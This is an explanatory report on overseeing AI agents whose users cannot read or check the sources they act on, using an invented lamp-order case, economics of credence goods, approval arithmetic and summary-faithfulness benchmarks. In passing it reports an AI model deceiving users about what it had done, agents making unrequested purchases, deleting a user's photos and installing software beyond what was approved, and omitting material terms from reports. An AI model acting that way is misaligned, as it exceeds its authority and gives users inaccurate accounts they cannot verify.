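# Overseeing AI agents that act on content their user cannot read or verify

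## An agent between a person and a source

An AI agent is an AI system that reads material, makes decisions and uses tools to act on behalf of its user, the person who sets the task. People now use agents to read web pages in languages they do not know, contracts they would struggle to follow and software files that no one can read unaided. The agent then orders the goods, accepts the terms or installs the software. It often asks for permission first, but the user must decide based only on the agent's account of what it read.

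### What an agent is and who uses one

Scholars and regulators define agents in slightly different ways. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that takes in information from its surroundings, decides with some independence how to respond, and acts to reach goals that a user has set. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) defines agents by their technical capacity to plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. The DRCF, a forum in which four British regulators coordinate their work on digital services, describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on behalf of users. Wang and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of degree and count chatbots such as ChatGPT as agents with little autonomy, while Kolt and the DRCF distinguish agents from systems that only produce content on request. An Associated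 Press story published by ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), illustrates the difference with email. A chatbot helps word a reply, whereas an agent can in theory read a colleague's message, work out an answer and send it.

An agent is built around a language model, which is software that produces text in response to text. Kolt explains that developers add planning, memory and tools to the model. Planning breaks a large task into smaller ones, and memory keeps information outside the model until the task calls for it. Tools connect the model to other software, so the agent can query a search engine, open an organisation's files or use the user's credentials to make a payment. If an agent has to read something before making a purchase, one tool fetches the material, the model works only on what that tool delivered, and another tool carries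 out the purchase.

Such errands are now a consumer product. Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up and that a quarter of them used it daily, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. These are the company's own figures, and the number of people who set up an agent is weaker evidence of use than the share who use it daily. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes how Muse draws up its own plan for a job and goes ahead once the user has authorised it.

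OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, became available on a cheaper subscription on 2 December 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that the minimum price fell from $100 to $20 a month and that the service opened in the United Kingdom for the first time. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. According to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, they can now sign in to websites and, for US subscribers on the $20 plan, complete purchases inside ChatGPT with the subscriber's approval. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises an example in which the agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". The user need never open the policy. British regulators have begun to respond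 to the spread of personal agents. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* records a joint statement of 30 October 2026 on how existing law applies to these agents.

### The source, the report and three kinds of material

The source is the original page, document or file that the agent read. The report is what the agent tells the user about the source and about what it did or proposes to do. A report may be several pages or a single line. In the television errand, the price-match policy is the source, and the message asking for approval is the report.

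Three kinds of source give users particular trouble: text in a foreign language, dense legal text, and binary files. Users cannot read the foreign text. With legal text, they may know every word and still not be able to work out what a clause obliges them to do, or which of two clauses prevails. Binary files, such as photographs and most of the software that people install, hold data in a form meant for machines, so people need software to display or interpret them. An image viewer lets anyone judge a photograph at a glance, but no ordinary program does the same for software, because its effects depend on what it does when it runs.

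### An invented example: the lamp order

This invented case contains all three kinds of material. The owner of a bicycle shop in Britain, who reads no Japanese, asks an agent to order 200 lamps from a maker in Japan. The maker's page includes the sentence 300個未満のご注文は返品できません, which means that customers cannot return orders of fewer than 300. The supply contract, 40 pages in English, renews for three years unless the owner gives notice 90 days before it ends. The lamps also need firmware, the software that runs inside a device, which the agent downloads as a binary file and installs. The agent reports "terms are standard, ready to order" and asks for the owner's approval, meaning permission for a stated action before the agent takes it.

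Both terms could hurt this shop, even though "standard" is arguably a fair word for them, since many suppliers refuse returns on small orders and many contracts renew automatically. The shop will have to keep any lamps it can't sell, and if it misses the date, it will be bound for another three years. The report also doesn't mention the firmware.

### Five steps from source to action

Between the maker's page and the purchase, the agent goes through five steps. The owner normally sees only the last two.

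| Step | What the agent does in the lamp order | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Loads the maker's page, the contract and the firmware file | Nothing |
| Conversion | Turns them into text that the language model can process | Nothing |
| Conclusion | Works out what the text means for an order of 200 lamps | Nothing |
| Report | Sends "terms are standard, ready to order" and asks for approval | The whole message |
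| Action | Places the order, enters into the contract, installs the firmware | The results, such as a payment or a delivery |

An error can occur at any of these steps. When the agent opens a source, it may load an old version of a page, or load the product page when the returns rule is on a different page. It may open a contract but not the schedule attached to it. The agent cannot use what it did not open in any later step, and it may have no sign that something is missing.

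Conversion is the step that users are least likely to know about. A web page reaches the agent as code, and a converter removes the code along with menus and anything else it classes as clutter, which can include the small print at the foot of the page. If a contract exists only as a scan, optical character recognition has to convert the image to text, and it sometimes misreads a character. Some agents work from screenshots instead, so the model itself has to read the characters. In the lamp order, if 300 is misread as 30, the rule appears to cover only orders of fewer than 30, and an order of 200 looks returnable. A tool with a length limit may also pass on only the beginning of a long document. The firmware is harder still, because the agent needs a specialised program to examine it, and that program extracts only readable fragments or a partial description. The agent can also install the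 file without examining it.

Even with a complete and accurate text, the agent can draw the wrong conclusion. The Japanese word 未満 means "fewer than", while 以上 means "or more". A model that confuses the two will read the rule as covering large orders instead of small ones. It might also translate the sentence correctly but fail to connect it with the figure of 200. Similar reversals happen in deployed systems. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Lovable that wrote an inverted access check, which blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. No step in building or publishing the software caught the mistake, and more than 170 applications were released with it.

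The report can go wrong even when every earlier step went right. The agent may have understood both the returns rule and the renewal clause and still have left them out, because its six-word report has to summarize a web page, 40 pages of contract and a file. The report can also be false about what the agent itself did. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news site's summary of an article in the newsletter Platformer, reports that OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. This account is second-hand and concerns a model that OpenAI withdrew.

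Finally, the action may differ from the request or from the report. An agent can enter 2,000 in the quantity field, or do something that the user never asked for. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, a journalist asked OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs in the neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to the journalist's card. The difference is less obvious in the lamp order, where the owner approves a message about ordering and the agent then installs firmware, which the message didn't cover.

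Errors in the three hidden steps reach the owner only through the report, which may look the same whichever error occurred. The agent might write "Terms are standard" after reading the returns rule and judging it ordinary, after mistaking the rule for its opposite, or after loading a page that left the rule out. The delivery will not reveal an error either, since 200 working lamps look the same whether or not the shop can send them back.

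The best evidence that this happens outside invented examples comes from the same collection. Wang and colleagues gathered 695 documented incidents from two public databases and sorted them by how much the agent did on its own. In 242 of them, the agent took the lead and the person only delegated the task, approved what the agent proposed or observed what it had done. The bicycle shop owner would belong in this group. The researchers found that in 40 of the 242, people could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it, and in 38, an error went unnoticed before it affected later steps or other people. Some incidents may count in both categories. They write that people in such cases receive "the finished product of a chain none of them observed".

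These counts describe what journalists and others reported, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates. They will miss many hidden errors, because an error that nobody discovers is not reported. The cases do show how late a user can discover an error. One user asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing. The user found out when a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

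The owner's position is an example of what economists call information asymmetry, in which one party to a relationship has better or different information than the other. It is a standard problem wherever people delegate. Kolt notes that the costs it causes tend to grow with the complexity of the work, including work the person delegating it could not do themselves. The law has long dealt with this problem with human agents. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law, agents must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts they know or should know, if the facts are material to their duties or the person they act for would want them. A human buyer who had read the maker's page would therefore have to mention the returns rule.

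The same Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the duty does not bind the software. Kolt borrows it only as a way of thinking about what AI agents ought to disclose. Even as a model, the duty is hard to apply because it is unclear what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". If the Japanese sentence dropped out during conversion, the language model never received the fact, although the agent as a whole had opened the page that contained it. A duty limited to what the model received would excuse the omission, and the owner would still have 200 lamps that the maker will not take back. The owner has only the six-word report to judge that risk by, so approving the order may add nothing to the agent's own judgement.

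## What it means to be unable to check

Four conditions can leave a user unable to check an agent's report. The user may lack access to the source, or may have it on screen and not understand it. Checking may be possible but take too much time, money or skill. Or the agent may act on an error that no outcome ever reveals. A remedy for one condition often leaves the others in place. For example, a link to the lamp maker's page gives the bicycle shop owner access to the original sentence, but the owner still can't read it because it is in Japanese.

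### Four conditions and some hard cases

Access fails when the user cannot open what the agent used. A web page may be behind a supplier's login, or the supplier may have changed it since the agent's visit. Access can also be partial. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI systems that carry out scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Without these, an outsider who can read the code may still be unable to confirm the result.

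A user can have the source open and still not understand what it means for the decision. This seems to be a common obstacle. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people deal with false statements from language models, most failures to verify appeared to stem from a lack of expertise or subject knowledge.

A user who is fluent in Japanese can access and understand 400 pages of Japanese text, but at two minutes a page, reading them takes more than 13 hours. Whether that is too long depends on the stakes. It would be unreasonable when buying a box of lamps, but ordinary care when buying a factory. Where the user lives also matters. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists intermittent connections, scarce local reference works, paywalls and the price of mobile data among the things that make an AI's answer slower and harder to verify in poorer settings.

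Now suppose the user reads no Japanese but has a colleague who does. The user can find out what the page says with perhaps five minutes of the colleague's time, so it makes sense to judge understanding by the help available as well as by what the user knows. The user still relies on someone else's account of the page, but that account does not come from the agent. The colleague may also be unable to say what a clause means in Japanese law.

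Errors also differ in how soon they come to light. An agent might book a restaurant in Osaka for a family and miss a line on the restaurant's page that rules out children under ten. The parents could not have read the line, but they learn of the mistake at the door that evening and will be warier of the next booking. An error can stay hidden much longer when an agent accepts terms that waive the user's right to go to court, even if the user could have read the clause in plain English two clicks away. The clause has no effect unless a dispute arises, and even then the user may accept a poor settlement and blame bad luck, without knowing that a better remedy once existed.

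Any one of the first three conditions is enough to stop the user from checking before approval. The absence of a revealing outcome stops the user from learning afterward. An owner who has approved fifty orders without seeing a problem has learned little about how reliable the reports are if problems would not have shown.

### Credence goods

Economists have studied this last problem for half a century. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after the purchase. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. The term added a third category to Phillip Nelson's earlier classification of search goods, such as coats, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and experience goods, such as restaurant meals, which a buyer judges by consuming them.

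*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) later restated the idea. It says the problem arises when the seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs, and when buying the diagnosis and the service together is cheaper than buying them separately. The customer can usually tell afterwards whether the service solved the problem, but not whether it was necessary. Both conditions are present in the lamp order, because the same agent reads the terms and places the order, and having someone else read the 40-page contract would mean paying for the diagnosis twice.

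The comparison is limited because the theory is mostly about fraud by sellers who profit from it, whereas an agent can mislead its user without that motive. Also, a driver whose car still rattles knows that the repair was insufficient, but the user will get no such warning from the lamps.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the advice to have a mechanic put the replaced part in the boot of the car. The old part proves that the mechanic changed it, but only a customer who can recognise a worn part can tell whether the change was necessary. The paper calls the ability to see which service the seller provided "verifiability", as distinct from "liability", a rule that protects customers from treatment too slight to solve the problem. An order confirmation gives the shop owner verifiability in this narrow sense, because it shows that the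 agent bought 200 lamps but not whether the terms suited the shop.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested both remedies in experimental markets where people or language models played the experts. Each customer had a large or a small problem with equal probability, and only the expert could tell which. Liability made the markets more efficient, but verifiability did not. When language models played both sides without liability, no transaction succeeded. The results suggest that a record of what an expert did is a poor substitute for responsibility for the result. They are weak evidence about long-term customers, because the games lasted a single round and experts could not build a reputation.

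### Why insight into the model is a different matter

Being unable to check an AI's work is a separate problem from the opacity that leads people to call AI a black box. A user who reads both languages can check a translation without knowing anything about the model that produced it. The owner could understand the model completely and still not know what the maker's page contains.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) bases its theory of AI explanations on this distinction. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the route, the person can trace it to check that it crosses no walls. By contrast, an AI that classifies a film review as positive might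 highlight the phrases that most influenced the classification. Those highlights may describe the model's reasoning well, but the person still has to read the whole review to learn whether early praise gives way to a negative verdict.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanations made the answer verifiable, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, they did not. In the remaining three, the team did better, but people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score also did better, so the explanation may have contributed nothing. This pattern supports the theory but is not an independent test of it, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as verifiable.

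The maze example also shows why omissions are hard to check. Fok and Weld point out that a faulty route does not prove that no sound route exists. They also expect that a drawing of the route to one exit would be little help in deciding which of three exits is nearest, because the person would need to see the other two routes. Much the same is true of a contract. If the agent cites page 212 of the 400, the Japanese-reading user can confirm in a minute that the clause is there, but finding out whether another page overrides it still takes 13 hours. A quotation therefore saves far more time in checking what a report includes than in checking what it leaves out. It also helps only people who know enough to use it, just as the maze solver has to know that a route may not pass through walls.

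### The case against uninformed approval

The central argument about approval has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Approval protects the user only if the user refuses wrong proposals more often than sound ones.
2. To do that, the user needs evidence that does not depend on the agent.
3. The user has only the agent's report.
4. The approval therefore adds no protection.

The claim about refusals follows from arithmetic. Let *e* be the error rate, the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong. Let *h* be the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the user refuses, and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of sound proposals that the user refuses. The user then approves e(1 − h) wrong proposals and (1 − e)(1 − f) sound ones, each as a share of all proposals. The share of approved actions that are wrong is

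e(1 − h) / [e(1 − h) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

Take 1,000 proposals and an error rate of 5%, which makes 50 wrong and 950 sound.

| Catch rate (h) | False alarm rate (f) | Wrong proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Share of approved actions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 45 | 855 | 5% |
| 80% | 10% | 10 | 855 | about 1.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 45 | 760 | about 5.6% |

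A user who refuses one proposal in ten at random prevents five wrong actions and loses 95 sound ones. The agent does less, and the actions it still takes are as likely to be wrong as before. The ratio of wrong to sound approvals is e/(1 − e) multiplied by (1 − h)/(1 − f), so refusals lower it only when *h* is greater than *f*, meaning that the user refuses a larger fraction of wrong proposals than of sound ones. The last row is also possible, because an agent that reads carefully and mentions every caveat may alarm its user more than one that missed them.

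The claim that the user needs independent evidence is less secure. Its strongest support is a message such as "terms are standard", which the agent may send whether it is right or wrong. Any rule the owner applies to those words gives the same answer either way, so *h* equals *f*. But messages can vary with the agent's errors, for example if an agent is wrong more often when it expresses doubt. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw an uncertainty rating for the whole answer said they searched the internet for about 51% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones. The user does need some signal that differs between wrong and sound proposals, but a well-calibrated expression of doubt can be one. Such doubt will not help when the converter has dropped the returns rule, because the model never receives the rule and so cannot express doubt about it.

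Users also bring general knowledge with them, so the claim that they have only the report is too strong. The owner knows that the shop does not need 2,000 lamps, and almost anyone would balk at a dozen eggs for $31. Such knowledge raises the catch rate, but only for errors that conflict with it. Suppose it exposes four in ten of the agent's errors, and the owner catches 90% of those and refuses 10% of all other proposals, whether wrong or sound. The overall catch rate is then 42%, and the share of wrong actions falls from 5% to about 3.3%. That protection is useful, but most of the remaining errors concern what this page or this contract contains, which is where the owner most needed help.

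Implausible details sometimes give away a wrong report, but language models are built to produce fluent text. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) states, "Plausibility is what generation produces; reliability is what verification has to check." In the uncertainty experiment, participants who saw no uncertainty cues did not check wrong answers significantly more often than correct ones. This result cannot rule out a small difference, but it gives little reason to count on people noticing errors unaided.

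Follow-up questions help more. If the owner asks "Can I send back unsold lamps?", the agent may return to the page and find the rule it left out. But the owner has to think of the question, and the omitted term may be one that nobody would expect. The answer also comes from the same agent, so if the agent misread 300 as 30, it will confirm just as confidently that an order of 200 is returnable. If the owner asks for the original sentence instead, they can show it to somebody else.

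In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) takes up a related problem in philosophy, which is how laypeople should evaluate expert testimony and decide which of several rival experts is most credible. The shop owner has no rival to compare the agent with. The owner may have the agent's track record, which is evidence about *e* but does not show whether this order is one of the bad ones. Fok and Weld observe that deferring to whoever has the better past record cannot make the pair more accurate than its better member.

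The ability to undo an action protects the user independently of approval. It reduces the loss from an error without changing the catch rate, and it works only if the user discovers the error in time. The family in Osaka can find another restaurant, but a user who never learns that they waived a right won't know to undo the waiver. In the lamp order, the agent left out the term that rules out returns.

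The most important objection is that the owner knows more than the agent about the shop's goals, including whether to stock these lamps at all and how much it can spend. An approval request lets the owner stop a purchase the shop does not want, even if the agent has researched it perfectly. It also establishes who authorised the action, which matters even when the request prevents no errors. But goals often depend on facts. The owner may want 200 lamps if the shop can return them and only 50 if it can't. If the agent's report omits the returns rule, the owner has real authority over the purchase but lacks a fact needed to decide correctly.

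A narrower version of the argument still holds. A user's approval adds no protection against errors about the source if a correct report would have looked the same to that user.

### When a check is worth its cost

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. These are self-reports, and the comparison works best for public facts. Users can't check the renewal clause in a private contract that way.

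Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what it prevents and what it costs. Call the loss from a wrong action L, the gain from a sound one G and the verification cost c. Compared with approving everything, checking prevents a loss of e × h × L on average. It also forgoes (1 − e) × f × G, because the user turns away some sound proposals. A check therefore pays when

e × h × L > c + (1 − e) × f × G.

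Suppose that 5% of the shop's lamp orders are wrong, and that a wrong order would cost the shop £2,000 while a sound one would earn it £200. A check that catches 80% of wrong orders and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones prevents £80 of expected loss per order and forgoes £19 of expected gain. The owner could therefore pay up to £61 for it, which would cover a colleague's time but probably not a solicitor's reading of the whole contract. If the check catches only 10% of wrong orders, it prevents £10 of loss and still forgoes £19 of gain, so the owner would do better to skip it even if it were free.

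Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a similar rule for workers who hand tasks to an AI. They multiply the chance that the AI is wrong by the chance that the worker detects the error and by the net value of correcting it, and subtract the burden of checking. They leave out false alarms and assume that each further bit of effort detects less and is more burdensome than the one before, so if the first few minutes of checking aren't worthwhile, no amount is. One worker may therefore check while another of nearly equal skill accepts everything. Huang and colleagues stress that this can happen without laziness or bias. A user who cannot read the source is the extreme case, because effort barely raises the chance of detection. The shop owner is also worse placed than the workers in the model, because on finding an error they can redo the task, while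 the owner can only refuse.

The cost of a check depends partly on who does it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this cost as the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the result is known, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler, the program that turns code into runnable software, can reveal an error in milliseconds, while a bad venture investment may take years to show. More experienced experts check faster, but they cost more per check if their wages rise faster than their experience saves time. Catalini and colleagues conclude that some tasks will be cheap to automate but unaffordable to verify, and that firms will have an incentive to automate them anyway.

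Law offers examples of both sides of the rule. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), attorneys now check AI-written briefs before filing them because court sanctions and malpractice claims have made missing an error worse than having to check. They are also trained to find errors. People without a lawyer can have just as much at stake and are far less likely to catch a mistake. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyses 153 accounts on Reddit by people who took legal problems to an AI. A minority compared several models, and some asked other Reddit users about the advice before acting, but far more did not mention verification at all. This evidence is only suggestive, since people may check without writing about it, but it is what the rule predicts for users whose checks would be difficult and unreliable.

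When no check is worth making, the user can still refuse. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of how people handle AI-generated content, gives its simulated users the same three options: accept, verify or discard. With the lamp figures, blind approval has an expected gain of £190 and an expected loss of £100, so the owner should approve. If the error rate were 10% instead of 5%, the gain would be £180 and the loss £200, and the owner should refuse. The gain and loss are equal at an error rate of about 9%. An owner who never sees an outcome that reveals an error cannot learn from experience whether the agent's error rate is above or below that level.

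## Whether a summary is faithful to its source

A shop owner who cannot learn an agent's error rate from past orders might look for it in published tests. Researchers have run many such tests on summaries, and an agent's report on a contract is a summary written for one decision. Such a report is faithful to the extent that it conveys its source without adding to it, changing it or leaving out anything that matters to the decision. Most published scores measure hallucinations, which are statements the source does not support, but not omissions.

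### Five kinds of error

The lamp contract renews for three years unless the owner gives notice 90 days before it ends. Suppose another clause lets the maker change its prices every January. An agent could misreport these terms in at least five ways.

| Error | Faulty summary | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "The contract ends unless you renew it." | The rule is the reverse. |
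| Addition | "It renews for three years at a 5% discount." | The contract contains no discount. |
| Omission | "The contract sets prices, delivery dates and payment terms." | Renewal is missing. |
| Widening | "You can stop the renewal by giving notice." | The 90-day deadline is missing. |
| Unsupported conclusion | "If the maker raises its prices, you can give notice and leave." | Both clauses exist, but notice only prevents a renewal. It does not end the current term. |

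Widening means dropping a condition, exception or limit, so that a claim covers more cases than it did in the source. In a summary of a medical trial, "the drug helped adults under 60" might become "the drug helps patients". Checking each part of an unsupported conclusion separately does not reveal the error, because each part passes. Language models are also prone to this error when they read. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 14 models accepted more than 65% of the unsupported claims that a set of true statements seemed to suggest.

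*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries in which people marked the errors, calls an addition "benign" if common knowledge or logic supports it and a reader would accept it. "Unwanted" errors either contradict the source or have no support anywhere, and "questionable" errors are those that judges disagree about. The paper also separates faithfulness from truth. If a passage says that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful.

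Even an addition that sounds like common knowledge is a risk for the shop owner. An agent might write that the owner can cancel if a delivery is late, because many supply contracts allow it, but this contract may not.

### What a reader can notice without the source

The owner can sometimes notice a contradiction without checking the source. They may know from other suppliers that such contracts usually renew automatically, or a later line of the report may mention a notice period that would make no sense if the contract simply ended. An addition can also look odd, such as a 5% discount that nobody negotiated. Such clues are often missing, since a wrong statement can be as plausible as the right one, but the owner at least has a statement to doubt.

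When a summary omits something, no sentence in it reveals the omission. Suppose one contract renews automatically and a second is identical except that it ends after its first term. "The contract sets prices, delivery dates and payment terms" accurately describes both, so the owner can't tell from the summary which contract it describes. Widening a claim by leaving out a condition is nearly as hard to notice. "You can stop the renewal by giving notice" gives no sign that the notice has a deadline.

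A follow-up question can still reveal an omission if the owner thinks to ask it. An experienced buyer might ask how the contract ends, but probably not whether returns start at 300 lamps.

Readers' overall impressions of a summary also seem to be a poor guide to its faithfulness. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people without medical training six summaries of medical research each. Experts wrote three of the summaries, and a language model wrote the other three after the reader had asked a chatbot at least three questions. The readers answered comprehension questions and rated each summary on nine qualities, including how faithful it seemed and how well it covered the key content. Their ratings barely correlated with their comprehension scores, with coefficients between -0.08 and 0.08. A sample of 50 cannot rule out a weak link, and many readers of the model's summaries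 got every question right, which left little variation to correlate. Comprehension also differs from spotting errors. But if readers can't tell from a summary how well they have understood the research, they probably can't tell what the summary left out.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

In a common method, researchers or a language model split the summary into claims small enough that each is either right or wrong. They then look for support for each claim in the source and combine the verdicts into a score.

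The summary "The contract renews for three years at a 5% discount, and you can stop this by giving notice" makes three claims. The contract supports the three-year renewal but not the discount. Whether it supports the claim about notice depends on how strict the checker is. A lenient checker will pass the claim because the contract does provide for notice, while a strict one will fail it because the summary omits the deadline. With the lenient checker, two of the three claims pass. The summary then scores 67% if the score is the share of supported claims, but it fails if every claim must be supported.

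Human annotators set the standard for such checks, and FaithBench shows how hard the work is. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, reviewed 660 summaries that ten models had written of 66 short passages. When they selected a phrase in a summary, a tool highlighted the sentences in the passage that were closest in meaning. At least two annotators judged each summary, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements.

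Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first round it was sometimes as low as 0. After discussion it rose to 0.748 for telling clean summaries from those with unwanted errors, but it was 0.58 when annotators also had to separate out the questionable cases. So specialists working alone still missed errors, even with a short passage and software that pointed to the relevant sentences. In a pilot run they also struggled with many of the sports stories because they did not know the European terminology.

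Because human annotation is slow and expensive, most large comparisons use software. This can be a detector, which is a small model trained to recognise unsupported text, or a model judge, which is a general-purpose language model instructed to do the same. Either can check claims one by one or judge the whole summary at once. Checking claims separately shows where a problem is, but it can miss an unsupported conclusion if splitting the summary removes the link between two true statements.

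### How far automatic checks agree with people

The usual measure of agreement is balanced accuracy. In the notation used earlier for the owner's refusals, let *h* now be the share of unfaithful summaries that the checker flags and *f* the share of faithful ones that it flags by mistake. Balanced accuracy is

(h + 1 − f) / 2.

It equals 50% when *h* equals *f*, meaning the checker flags faithful and unfaithful summaries equally often. An owner's refusals then give no protection.

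On FaithBench, popular detectors and judges came close to that point. The best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, reached about 58%. The scores are low partly because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which several well-known checkers disagreed, reasoning that software can already find the obvious errors. The scores therefore apply to hard cases and would be misleading as estimates for ordinary ones.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, testing detectors and model judges on four datasets with human labels. GPT-4o had the best average balanced accuracy, 77.4%, when it judged whole summaries. Its accuracy was lower, at 73.0%, when it checked claims one at a time, although several of the small detectors did better that way. On FaithBench alone, the best checker reached 68.8%, even though Tamber and colleagues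 had removed the benign and questionable cases, on which people disagree.

Tamber and colleagues then built a better judge, FaithJudge. To assess a summary, it uses other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. With nine such examples and OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84%. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones (13%). Some of the remaining disagreement may come from mistakes in the human labels, since they found some there.

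That level of protection would be useful to a shop owner, but FaithJudge requires people to have already read the same document and marked the errors in other summaries of it. People can do this for a fixed set of test articles, but not for a private contract that arrived this morning. The judges in both studies are also old, and current models may agree with people more closely.

### Why most scores ignore omissions

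A faithfulness test checks whether the source supports each claim in the summary. The owner's renewal clause is in the source but not in the summary, so the test misses it. A one-line summary that states only the maker's name would get a perfect score, and so would one that copies all 40 pages. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge the copying problem and treat a summary's usefulness as a largely separate question.

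To catch omissions, researchers have to decide first what the reader needs from the source and then check how much of it the summary contains. This is usually called coverage. Listing what the reader needs is the difficult part. A good summary of a long contract leaves out nearly everything in it, so an omission is an error only if the missing item matters to somebody's decision. The deadline for notice, for example, matters to a shop owner who may want to leave after a year but hardly at all to one who is about to retire and sell the shop.

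Omissions are hard to score because there is no single correct list to score them against, and even experts given the same task choose differently. In the ReLay study, three medical annotators chose, from ten candidate questions about each piece of research, the ones that best tested a lay reader's understanding. On a shared set of ten abstracts, their choices overlapped by only 41%, measured as the questions they had in common divided by all the questions they picked between them. Chan and colleagues point out that this measure is strict and that several different selections can be reasonable.

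ReLay is valuable because it measured both coverage and faithfulness. The readers had recorded which extra explanations they wanted and had asked questions, so Chan and colleagues could check how many of these needs a summary met, separately from whether the source supported its claims. They tested five models, with and without information about the reader. The figures below are for GPT-5.2. "Profile" means a structured list of facts about the reader, such as education, health knowledge and interests.

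| Measure (GPT-5.2) | No information about the reader | With the reader's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the source supports | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| Readers' questions answered | 42.5% | 56.4% |
| Requested explanations given | 32.9% | 55.4% |
| Added explanations that medical literature supports | 64.2% | 50.9% |

Without the profile, the summaries contained almost no unsupported claims but left more than half of the readers' questions unanswered. They would rank as excellent on a leaderboard that reported only the top row. Some of the unanswered questions may not count as omissions, because the research abstract may not have answered them either. But the gap is wide, and it shows that a high faithfulness score implies little about coverage.

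With the profile, the model explained more and its coverage improved, but a larger share of its explanations lacked support. The bottom row probably overstates this problem, since Chan and colleagues checked each explanation against only five extracts from medical papers, and a true statement may not appear in any of them. GPT-5.2 also judged its own summaries, although medical annotators validated its verdicts on faithfulness. The same trade-off appeared in the other models. An agent that knows the owner's business would probably face it too, because the more it tailors a report to the shop, the more it has to add to the words of the contract.

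Readers' average comprehension score was higher with the model's personalised summaries (9.83) than with the experts' standard ones (9.03). Of the 50 readers, 27 did better and 13 did worse. Most of the declines were a single point, but in some of the larger ones the conversation with the chatbot introduced speculation or drew the reader away from the main findings. The readers who used the model could also ask questions first, and they always saw the experts' summaries before the model's, so the gain may not come from personalisation alone.

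### What harder tests have found

The best-known ranking of models by hallucination comes from Vectara, which sells AI search tools and the detector used to produce the ranking. Its original test used about 1,000 articles, half of them shorter than about 217 words. Over time, the leading models all came to have similar scores near the top, so the test no longer separated them well.

The replacement has more than 7,700 articles, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Some run to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words. Slightly over half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for a processor. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on them. Each model receives one article at a time, with instructions to use only the text, infer nothing and keep the summary to at most 20% of the original length. Vectara's detector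 scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Articles that a model declines to summarize don't count toward its hallucination rate. Vectara reports the share of articles answered separately, so that a model cannot lower its rate unnoticed by refusing difficult articles.

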